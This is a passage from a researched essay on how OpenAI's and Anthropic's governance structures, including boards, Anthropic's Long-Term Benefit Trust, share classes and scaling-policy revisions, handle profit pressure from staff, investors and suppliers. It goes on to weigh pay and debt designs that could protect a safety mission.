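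The last change attracted attention because it removed every mention of safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed it, wrote that OpenAI was making profits "a higher priority than the safety of its products", as Gioino reports. He also argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission didn't include the word.

The missing word, "safely," is weaker evidence of a changed mission than it seems. OpenAI says it adopted the shorter wording in 2019, and the nonprofit's articles of incorporation use it too, according to the April letter from Not For Private Gain (2025). The tax return may have been updated to match wording that other documents had used for years. The return had included "safely" only since 2022, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI. The attorneys general also required OpenAI to keep publishing its 2018 charter,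 which includes long-term safety among its principles.

The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more revealing. OpenAI kept that phrase for five years after it began taking investors' money, then dropped it from its tax filing for the year in which investors made their funding conditional on receiving ordinary stock. OpenAI submitted that filing after the restructuring, so the new wording probably recorded a change that had already happened. None of the published demands from investors, staff or suppliers concerned the wording.

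### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has weakened its best-known safety commitment, though it has had no public revolt or restructuring like OpenAI's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. The original version, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

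Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in March and May 2025 but kept its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The May revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The timing suggests that the coming release affected the rule, although a company is also most likely to discover that a rule is impractical when it first has to follow it.

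The much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In a passage of the new policy quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the company argues that the world could become "less safe" if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

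Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports and reviews by outside experts. Anthropic gave up a fixed limit on its behaviour while telling the public more about its risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company has basically abandoned hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still credits the company for admitting this rather than silently breaking the promise later or changing the policy just before a release.

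Anthropic attributed the change to competitors and governments, not employees or suppliers. The timing also suggests that supplier bills did not simply force the change, since the minimum payments to Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the promise.

If Anthropic was already negotiating in February, the contracts it expected to sign could instead have influenced its policy before it owed anything. In the earlier example, a take-or-pay contract more than doubled the cost of a six-month delay. Signing such a contract is a serious risk for a company that has promised to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind, and dropping the promise reduces that risk. Drafts and board papers from those months could show whether anyone connected the promise to the contracts.

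Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026. Frequent small revisions let a company correct mistakes quickly, but they make gradual loosening harder to notice because each version differs little from the last.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

A company might loosen its safety commitments because its staff and suppliers pressed it to, because it feared losing to competitors, or because its leaders honestly concluded that the commitments were a mistake. Most of the events at OpenAI and Anthropic fit all three explanations.

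Competition is the strongest alternative explanation for a change in mission. Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians at only one or two companies would bring society little benefit, since other companies would rush to take the opportunities they gave up. An executive who believes this could drop a promise to pause even if they owned no shares. Leaders may also have changed their minds. OpenAI's founders made their plans before they had any products, when they could hardly have known what AI would cost to build.

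Competition also gives employees and suppliers some of their leverage, since their outside options are usually the company's competitors. When competition works through the staff, competition and staff pressure are not separate causes of a change. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have made the same change if it had faced the same competitors but paid its employees in cash.

Founders and managers may also pull a company toward profit. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of letting the for-profit business overshadow the mission so that they could enrich themselves, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the jury never ruled on this. Even directors with no conflict of interest can make poor decisions, so a weak safety decision may be only a mistake. Weiss distinguishes conflicts from failures of competence, and points out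 that outside directors often know less about a product's risks than the people who built it.

Each explanation would leave somewhat different evidence:

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff or suppliers | Records of directors giving up a safety measure to keep them from leaving |
| Outside investors | Funding agreements that require the change by a certain date |
| Founders or managers | Internal plans for the change from before anyone outside asked for it |
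| Competitors | Similar changes at companies that pay staff differently or own their chips |
| A sincere change of mind | The same reasons in private writing from before money was at stake, and support from informed people with no equity |

By this standard, outside investors have the best-documented role in OpenAI's restructuring, and regulators have the best-documented role in limiting it. The evidence of influence by staff and suppliers is strong for the replacement of the board in 2023 but thin for what came afterwards. That may partly reflect what companies have to disclose, since funding conditions reach the press and regulators but a director's private worry that researchers will resign does not. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in 2026 (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). A public prospectus would reveal more of its contracts, though probably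 not what its directors were worried about.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with other developers would be more informative than studying either one alone. If developers that own their chips and depend less on equity loosened their safety policies at the same time and by as much, competition would be the better explanation. If only the companies with powerful suppliers and equity-rich staff did so, that would support the superstakeholder argument. However, there are only a handful of companies to compare, and they copy one another's policies.

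Anthropic's explanation can be tested more directly. The company says it dropped its promise to pause because competitors would not stop and governments had not made them. If governments find a way to slow every leading developer at once, as Amodei and other signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have asked them to, Anthropic could restore the promise without falling behind, and competition would no longer explain a refusal to do so.

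## Whether boards, trusts and share classes hold the pressure back

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up legal protections for their missions. People who want such a company to earn more can vote its directors out, sue them, resign, or withhold something the company needs. The table shows which of these actions each protection blocks.

| Protection | Votes | Lawsuits over lost profit | Resignations | Withheld supplies |
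|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation status | No | Mostly | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's power to choose directors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's trust | For four of seven board seats | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's founder share | For the other three seats | No | No | No |
| Non-voting stock for suppliers | Yes, for those suppliers | No | No | No |

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter is right that these defences do little to restrain employees and suppliers directly. No court will order an engineer to keep working for a company she wants to leave, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a rival. A supplier must honour its existing contracts, but its customer's charter cannot make it sign new ones.

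Legal limits can still help indirectly, because threatening a board achieves little if the board has no power to give way. If OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the company dropped safety from its mission, the directors could not simply agree, since California's attorney general would have 21 days' notice and could object. Such limits would not have helped in November 2023, when the staff demanded that the directors resign, because a director is always free to resign.

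### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

The duty to balance profit against a public benefit protects directors from investors who sue over a costly safety delay, but it gives much less help to someone who thinks the directors are neglecting the mission. Shareholders who sue to enforce this duty must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth if that is less.

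Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue if they believe the board is ignoring the company's public purpose. At $83 a share, 2 per cent of the company was worth $30 billion, a stake only a few of the largest investors could have put together. Now anyone with about 24,100 shares can sue, including many of Anthropic's employees, who could do so without leaving their jobs.

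A plaintiff who challenged how directors balanced competing interests would probably lose, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Suppose the board launches a model that it expects to earn $5 billion, despite an internal report of a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the gain. A court would ask whether the directors had read and considered the report, but would be very unlikely to redo the calculation.

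Delaware's statute also provides that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions. A director with $50 million in shares can vote on a safety delay, and the court will still defer to her judgement. Directors must consider the interests of people whom an accident would hurt, but those people have no right to sue to enforce that duty. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit, but it writes the report itself.

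Charity law gives OpenAI's mission stronger enforcers, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who own no OpenAI stock and don't need to persuade a court that they are shareholders. They can also negotiate, as they did in 2025, but an agreement with officials can change. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI will ask for changes to the October 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic's listing has already weakened the case for such changes, since the public paid Anthropic $91.6 billion for shares despite the trust and the founders' majority.

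### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors, neither Microsoft nor any other shareholder can take over the board. The Foundation has less direct power over individual models. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. An approved launch therefore goes ahead unless the committee steps in. To do so, the committee must learn of a problem in time and be sure enough to act.

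Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but says outsiders can hardly judge how well it works because the company has to publish so little.

The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, is kept off the company's board, which partly addresses the overlap. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

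The committee can also hold back a single model without dismissing anyone, which is a milder step than the directors took in 2023. Employees are less likely to revolt over a postponed launch than over the dismissal of a chief executive they like. A delay just before a share sale would be a harder test of this power, because it could cost many employees hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How Anthropic's trust works

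Directors normally answer to stockholders through elections, legal duties and pay in shares, as Anthropic notes in its explanation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's benefit corporation status loosens directors' legal duties to stockholders, and the trust elects most of the directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees held a special class of stock, Class T, that let them elect a growing number of directors. Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It needs additional approval for one of those four seats, so it can fill only three on its own.

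The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and can stay as long as their colleagues keep reappointing them. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Four were in office when Anthropic filed for its listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
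- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the trustees made their name in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Their backgrounds may matter less than it seems, since they can appoint directors who know more about AI than they do. But they still have to recognise the right people and notice when those people are wrong.

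Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A trustee who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to work through several other people. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the stock market filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could advise the directors or replace some of them, and the new directors could then instruct the executives. This might take weeks. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board.

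The trust receives advance notice of some major steps. Under the company's certificate of incorporation before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The trust has also been slow to use its main power, appointing directors. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. That left the trust and the other shareholders with three directors each. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so his side would have won a vote that split along these lines. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave up their majority for more than four months without employees or suppliers having to do anything.

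### Anthropic's five classes of stock

At its listing in November 2026, Anthropic separated votes from profits more thoroughly than most technology companies do.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |
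| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors and decide matters such as mergers in a general vote. The founders can decide that vote with their Class F shares alone, and Anthropic can't dilute their majority by issuing more stock. The company warns, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

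This arrangement lets the founders put the mission first, mostly at other shareholders' expense. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described Amodei's stake as one of the smallest of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The seven founders together own about 9 per cent of Anthropic. If they voted for a measure that lowered its value by $10 billion, they would lose about $930 million and the other shareholders would lose about $9 billion. The losses would be split the same way if the measure turned out to be a mistake.

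The founders' control has two limits. If most of them can't agree on how to cast the Class F votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one is undecided. If 60 per cent of Class A votes are in favour, 60 per cent of the founders' votes also count in favour, so the public investors decide the matter. The founders' share of the vote also lapses if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then hold the general vote, while the trust would keep its four directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

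Founder control also protects a mission only as long as the founders want to protect it. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept control of Ben & Jerry's through a dual-class share structure when they took the company public in 1984, but Unilever still bought it in 2000.

Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no say in the general vote. The share class doesn't affect their contracts, including Google's right to defer funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares convert to Class A and gain votes. Those votes would matter little while the founders have their majority, but much more if the founder share lapsed.

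Giving shares away doesn't always mean giving up the votes. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

### Who can override the trust

Anthropic has long had a way to remove its guardians if they go badly wrong. The company calls it a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch.

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against documents, from November 2025 anyone who wanted to change the trust by amending Anthropic's certificate needed either 85 per cent of the voting power or the consent of several groups, including the holders of 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock. Shareholders with just over 15 per cent of the votes could therefore block the first route. If the seven founders had equal stakes, any two of them could block the second, because the other five would hold only 71 per cent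 of that stock.

By early October 2026 the certificate had changed, and loops found no clause in it that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required a supermajority of several share classes and the trust's own consent. Any provision for dissolving the trust was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The structure Anthropic adopted for its listing changed who has the most power over the trust. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule it, that power belongs to the very people identified as a risk in the superstakeholder argument. Amazon and Google have no say, and ordinary investors cannot overrule the trust by themselves. Changing the structure still takes broad agreement, but that would be little obstacle to a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where 97 per cent of the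 staff signed the letter against the board. That share would meet even the old requirement of 85 per cent.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff had to threaten to leave to get him back, and they needed Microsoft's offer to hire them to make the threat believable. If the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust outvoted the other three and dismissed Amodei, and the founders and most employees wanted him back, they could change the trust through a vote.

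Voting is much easier than resigning, because an employee who votes doesn't have to find another job, give up unvested shares or trust a rival's promise to replace them. If the trust's directors held back a model and lowered Anthropic's value by 5 per cent, an employee with $17.5 million in stock would lose $875,000. She might never resign over that, but she could easily vote to replace the directors.

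The employees' votes could also protect the trust. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on "specified protections". If the founders need the employees' consent to overrule the trust, a mission-minded workforce could refuse. Hart and Zingales's theory gives some reason to expect this, since the shareholders in their model follow their conscience when they vote but hardly at all when they sell. Employees who would sign a letter because everyone else had might think harder about how to vote, particularly in a secret ballot.

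Whether Class E strengthens or weakens the trust therefore depends on employees' views. Anthropic pays its employees mostly in stock, and its workforce will turn over many times as the company grows.

### Why most critics expect too little resistance

Most academic critics expect mission guardians to give way to pressure for profit. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable, because guardians can't stop scarce staff and suppliers from leaving. Weiss emphasises that investors can withhold the next round of funding and that an irreplaceable founder can block a focus on safety. In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir write that public-interest directors usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, "rendering their influence largely symbolic" (quoted in Fried and Reiter).

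The retreat of OpenAI's board in 2023 fits this view. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause also fits, if the trust or its directors had doubts about the decision. But outsiders can't tell whether trustees and directors who avoid a public fight fear management, agree with it or have won concessions in private.

"Largely symbolic" is also too strong a description for OpenAI. Its directors dismissed Altman, and it took pressure from nearly the whole staff and from Microsoft, a company worth trillions of dollars, to reverse the decision. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake now gives it financial influence as well, but also aligns it more closely with the commercial interests it is supposed to resist.

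### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of too much resistance

Fried and Reiter base their warning about too much resistance on the guardians' incentives. Investors can measure profit and pay managers for producing it. Nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so a company can't reward guardians for achieving it. If investors also can't dismiss the guardians, they answer only to themselves. The critics use the same lack of incentives to explain why guardians will give in, but Fried and Reiter argue that people who answer to no one may just as easily be reckless.

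Their main evidence is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who choose their own successors, protect the brand and its "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finances.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, overrode Unilever's objections and announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Opponents boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

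The directors thought that selling ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls was inconsistent with the company's mission, but in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling there permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also defeated their own purpose. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses.

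They see the same double trouble in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

It is doubtful that the Ben & Jerry's directors had too much power. They lost because Unilever controlled operations and could make its own deal with the licensee. If they had also controlled the licence, they would have hurt Unilever's investors just as much but might have achieved their aim. The case shows the danger of giving guardians enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it. Some of Unilever's losses in those years also had other causes, such as investors' hostile reaction in January 2022 to its £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers, but doesn't say which.

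OpenAI is a harder case for both sides. Fried and Reiter write that the directors dismissed Altman "apparently at least in part" because they thought the safety mission demanded it, whereas the outside investigators attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. The decision threatened to destroy the company only because the staff could leave together and Microsoft could hire them. The event therefore supports both the theory that the directors went too far for a company that depended on its staff and the theory that they were too weak to carry out their decision.

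In both companies, the guardians did little in public for years and then took a drastic step, perhaps partly because they had few moderate options. A board that can only dismiss a chief executive will tolerate many small problems, and when it does act, it will do so in the most disruptive way. If so, giving guardians smaller powers that they can use often would make both inaction and drastic action less likely. OpenAI's safety committee, which can delay one model, is closer to this than the old board was, but Anthropic's trust is not, because its strongest power is to change the directors.

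Fried and Reiter accept that two failures among three companies are also not much to generalise from. They don't claim that such guardians will always do harm, and they admit that OpenAI's may turn out to be "just right". They advise that investors should want a kill switch and that regulators should not expect many companies to appoint guardians without one. They also acknowledge the switch's drawback, which is that guardians whom investors can dismiss are less able to protect the public.

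That paper came out in May 2026, five months before Anthropic described its new structure. Fried and Reiter treat the switch as a way for a supermajority of investors to protect themselves. Public shareholders now have less protection from Anthropic's guardians than Fried and Reiter assumed, unless the founders and employees want the same outcome. In a dispute over a delayed launch, all three groups would probably agree, because they all own stock. In a dispute over whether the founders are running the company well, ordinary shareholders could lack the support of the founders and employees.

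### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large businesses, particularly in Denmark, since long before AI companies existed. Earlier studies found, to many economists' surprise, that these businesses were about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. This is evidence against the idea that a board with no personal claim on the profits usually runs a company badly.

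In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen compared 113 Danish companies controlled by foundations and found that those whose foundations kept more distance from management performed better. A foundation has more distance if, for example, different people sit on its board and the company's. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that trustees who are separate from the company judge it by its results, much as an outside owner would, while people who sit on both boards become involved in the managers' decisions and find it harder to criticise them.

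By this standard, Anthropic's separate trustees are better placed than OpenAI's overlapping boards. The study measured financial performance, though. Distance helped foundations insist on profit, but it may not help them insist on safety, which requires detailed knowledge of what the company is building. Placing an observer such as Christiano in the boardroom is an attempt to get that knowledge without sharing responsibility for the company's commercial decisions.

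The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 per cent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77 per cent of the votes, and it has used that power to make the company more competitive. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs, the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the directors would accept. The chairman and six other independent directors left, and the head of the foundation took over as chairman.

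A trust that controls a company can still give way to pressure from employees, as happened at Hershey, the American chocolate company. Hershey's controlling trust supports a school for children from poor families, and in 2002 the trust tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single investment. Workers and neighbours feared for their jobs and town, and public opinion was on their side. The trust had the votes to sell and a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, but it abandoned the sale after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. Those employees wanted stability, though, and most of them had far less to gain from a higher share price than an AI researcher has.

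Fried and Reiter argue that companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk are poor models for OpenAI because their missions fit so well with investors' interests. When Hershey sells more chocolate, its controlling trust has more money for the Milton Hershey School. When Novo Nordisk earns more, its foundation can pay for more research. A trustee can therefore serve the mission by asking managers for better financial results, which employees who own shares also want.

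At an AI company, the guardians matter most when the mission requires the company to earn less. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity with $25 billion of planned spending on health and resilience, so it benefits from a higher share price, just as Hershey's school does. But it can also stop an unsafe model, and may have to lower the share price by doing so. The record of foundation-owned firms gives good reason to think the foundation can do well as a charitable shareholder, but little evidence about whether it would stop an unsafe model when that lowers the share price.

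Other mission-controlled companies avoid this conflict by having no outside investors. Fried and Reiter's examples are Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia. These companies can fund their growth from earnings, and their guardians can give up profit without betraying anyone who bought shares. Anthropic, whose computing commitments alone will average about $117 billion a year until 2030, could hardly have been built without outside investors.

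## Ways to pay staff and suppliers without creating the pressure

A board or trust can resist staff and suppliers who want a higher share price, but paying them differently might change what they want. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers shares that depend on safety and loans that become expensive if the company abandons its mission. Simpler options include paying more in cash and changing when staff may sell their shares.

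### Shares that depend on safety

A performance share unit is a promise of shares whose final number depends on results, usually over three years. Under the chapter's proposal, staff would get more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

Suppose an engineer has 100,000 of these units. If her company releases a new model now, its share price will rise to $12, but the company will have a 50% chance of missing its safety goals. If it tests the model first, the share price will be $10 and the company will certainly meet its goals. The table shows the average value of her grant, depending on how much of it she would lose if the company missed its goals.

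| Part of the grant that depends on safety | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| 5 per cent | $1.17 million | $1 million |
| One-third | $1 million | $1 million |
| Half | $900,000 | $1 million |

She prefers the tests only if more than a third of the grant depends on safety. If the company noticed only half of its failures, that threshold would rise to two-thirds.

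Shares she already owns weaken the scheme further. If she has 200,000 ordinary shares from earlier years, an early release adds $400,000 to their value. Even if her whole new grant depended on safety, the early release would cost her only $400,000 of it on average, so she would still have no financial reason to prefer the tests. The scheme therefore suits a new company better than one like Anthropic, whose employees already hold stock worth about $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

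Someone also has to decide whether the company met its goals. Boards normally set executives' pay, but a board that was drifting toward profit could declare the goals met regardless. According to the chapter, an outside body similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would therefore be a better judge. That body would have to withstand pressure from staff. If each of 5,300 employees had a $1 million grant and half of it depended on safety, one unfavourable ruling would cost them $2.65 billion in total. They could threaten to resign over that, just as they could over a cancelled share sale.

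A penalty for accidents gives people who know about one a reason to hide it. The company could instead reward staff for finishing tests and reporting faults, though it could finish every test and still release a dangerous model.

Some harms appear only after the shares have vested. Biased output may come to light within months, but a researcher whose shares vest in 2029 has nothing left at stake in the scheme if her work contributes to a disaster in 2036. According to the chapter, recruits would reject much longer vesting periods. For someone who values money 15 per cent less for each year she has to wait, $1 million in ten years is worth about $197,000 today, so the company would have to promise her about five times as much as if it paid her now.

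A company could reserve the right to take shares back after they vest. But OpenAI's exit agreements, which relied on a similar power, discouraged departing staff from talking about safety at all.

### The record of pay tied to social goals

Many large companies already link part of their executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as cutting emissions or hiring a more diverse workforce. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined 97 of the largest American companies and found that just over half did this in 2020. Most of the companies that disclosed the share tied between 1.5 and 3 per cent of the chief executive's pay to these goals. Outsiders could hardly ever check whether the goals were demanding.

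According to *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review of the research, the law professor David Walker also considers these incentives too small to change behaviour in his paper *The Economic (In)significance of Executive Pay ESG Incentives* (2022).

Executives also nearly always meet their ESG goals. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) compared these goals with the financial goals in annual bonus plans at S&P 500 companies.

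| | ESG goals | Financial goals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with results to compare | 247 | 479 |
| Met or beat every goal | 188 (76 per cent) | 212 (44 per cent) |
| Missed every goal | 6 (2 per cent) | 107 (22 per cent) |

Microsoft's board, for example, based a tenth of Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus for 2022 on culture, diversity and sustainability, and paid 165 per cent of that part. The next year it paid 110 per cent, partly because Nadella had carried out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

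Badawi and Bartlett doubt that executives meet these goals so often because they work hard at them, since companies that met every goal did not reliably get better ESG ratings afterwards, and more of their shareholders voted against the pay plans. The ratings may be poor measures themselves. The missed goals are stronger evidence, because executives seem to miss more often when someone else can check the result. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one goal, over a third missed one for worker safety, which they typically measured by the injury rate they report to a regulator.

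Other studies are more favourable. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen finds that important ESG outcomes improved after companies adopted such pay, though financial results did not. *Feet to the Fire* also cites a 2023 study by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein in which companies that linked pay to climate goals later cut their emissions. But *CEO Compensation*, using global data from 2015 to 2024, finds no meaningful cut in companies' direct emissions after they added environmental bonuses. Researchers disagree about whether bonuses reduce emissions even though companies can measure emissions in tonnes, so it will be much harder to tell whether bonuses make AI safer.

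*Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, Schmid and Wang, 2024) finds that explicit pay targets work for goals a company can measure precisely, but that leaving pay to the board's judgement can work better for vaguer goals, such as community engagement. Most of AI safety is closer to the vaguer kind, so this result favours discretion. But discretion relies on the board's judgement, and safety-linked pay is meant to protect a company whose board may be giving way to pressure for profit.

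Another drawback of precise targets, Bebchuk and Tallarita warn, is that people neglect whatever their bonus doesn't cover. If an AI company paid staff a bonus when its model passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, staff might spend less time on dangers nobody has written a test for.

Safety-linked pay could still help indirectly. *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives* (Gomez, 2025) reports that executives' pay depends about 20 per cent less on the share price after their company adds an ESG goal. A cash bonus for a goal that everyone meets is in effect a salary, and if it replaces shares, it reduces the motive to push the price up. The company could get the same effect more honestly by raising salaries.

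The company may also add safety goals to its pay plans mainly for appearances. *Beyond ESG* (Gantchev and Giannetti, 2026) finds that shareholders are more likely to approve a pay plan that includes such goals, and concludes that companies add them to appease shareholders.

### Loans that penalise a company for dropping its mission

A young company pays in shares because it lacks cash, so another approach is to raise cash from people who care about the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses two kinds of debt that law professors designed for this purpose.

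Dorothy Lund proposed the corporate social responsibility bond, which a company has to repay only if it fails to meet agreed social goals. An AI company could raise $1 billion this way and spend it on salaries and computing power. If dropping its safety commitments would add $800 million to its value but force it to repay the $1 billion, its owners would lose $200 million. Employees who held shares would therefore have a reason to defend the commitments. Bondholders would also have a reason to watch the company closely, because they get their money back only if it breaks its promise.

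Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean proposed "flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares dilute everyone else's.

For example, an AI business worth $12 billion might owe $2 billion and have a billion shares. The shares would be worth $10 billion in total, or $10 each. Abandoning the mission would raise the business's value to $14 billion. If the debt is FLY paper, it would then turn into 500 million new shares.

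| | Value of the business | Debt | Number of shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its mission | $12 billion | $2 billion | 1 billion | $10.00 |
| Abandons it, with ordinary debt | $14 billion | $2 billion | 1 billion | $12.00 |
| Abandons it, with FLY paper | $14 billion | none | 1.5 billion | $9.33 |

An engineer with 100,000 shares would gain $200,000 if a company with ordinary debt abandoned its mission, but would lose about $67,000 if the company had FLY paper instead.

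The penalty stops deterring existing owners once the business would be worth more than $15 billion without its mission, because they would then gain despite the dilution. At $20 billion, each share would be worth $13.33. AI companies may face temptations of that size, and a company would have to set the number of new shares years before knowing how large the temptation would be.

The lenders' interests could change too. In the example, they would exchange a $2 billion loan for shares worth $4.67 billion. People who bought the debt to protect the mission might not want that, but if they could sell it to a hedge fund, the company could end up with a creditor that would profit if the mission failed.

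Both contracts also need a definition of failure that a court could apply. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026 and said that keeping it might have made the world less safe. Its lenders could have called this a breach, even though the company described it as a better way to serve the same mission.

According to the chapter, the main obstacle is a shortage of willing buyers. The buyer of a social responsibility bond loses everything she lent if the company succeeds in its mission, so she is in effect making a donation that the company must return if it misbehaves. In OpenAI's early history, cash donations covered less than 2 per cent of what it thought it needed, which suggests that little money is available on such terms. FLY paper requires a smaller sacrifice. If ordinary lenders charged 8 per cent, supporters of the mission who accepted 2 per cent would give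 up $120 million a year on a $2 billion loan.

A private startup can borrow only from institutions and rich individuals. A listed company such as Anthropic could also sell these bonds to the public, so the chapter's objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2025. The most similar debt in wide use is the sustainability-linked bond, whose interest rate usually rises a little if the borrower misses a target. That penalty is far too small to offset the profits an AI company could make by dropping a safety rule.

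### Capped returns

A company can also keep paying in equity but cap how much each holder can earn, as OpenAI did from 2019 to 2025. A cap low enough to affect behaviour is expensive when competitors have none. Suppose a recruit thinks her shares have a 10 per cent chance of being worth $10 million and a 90 per cent chance of being worth $500,000. Their expected value to her is $1.45 million. A cap of $2 million reduces that to $650,000, so the company has to pay her another $800,000 in cash to make up the difference.

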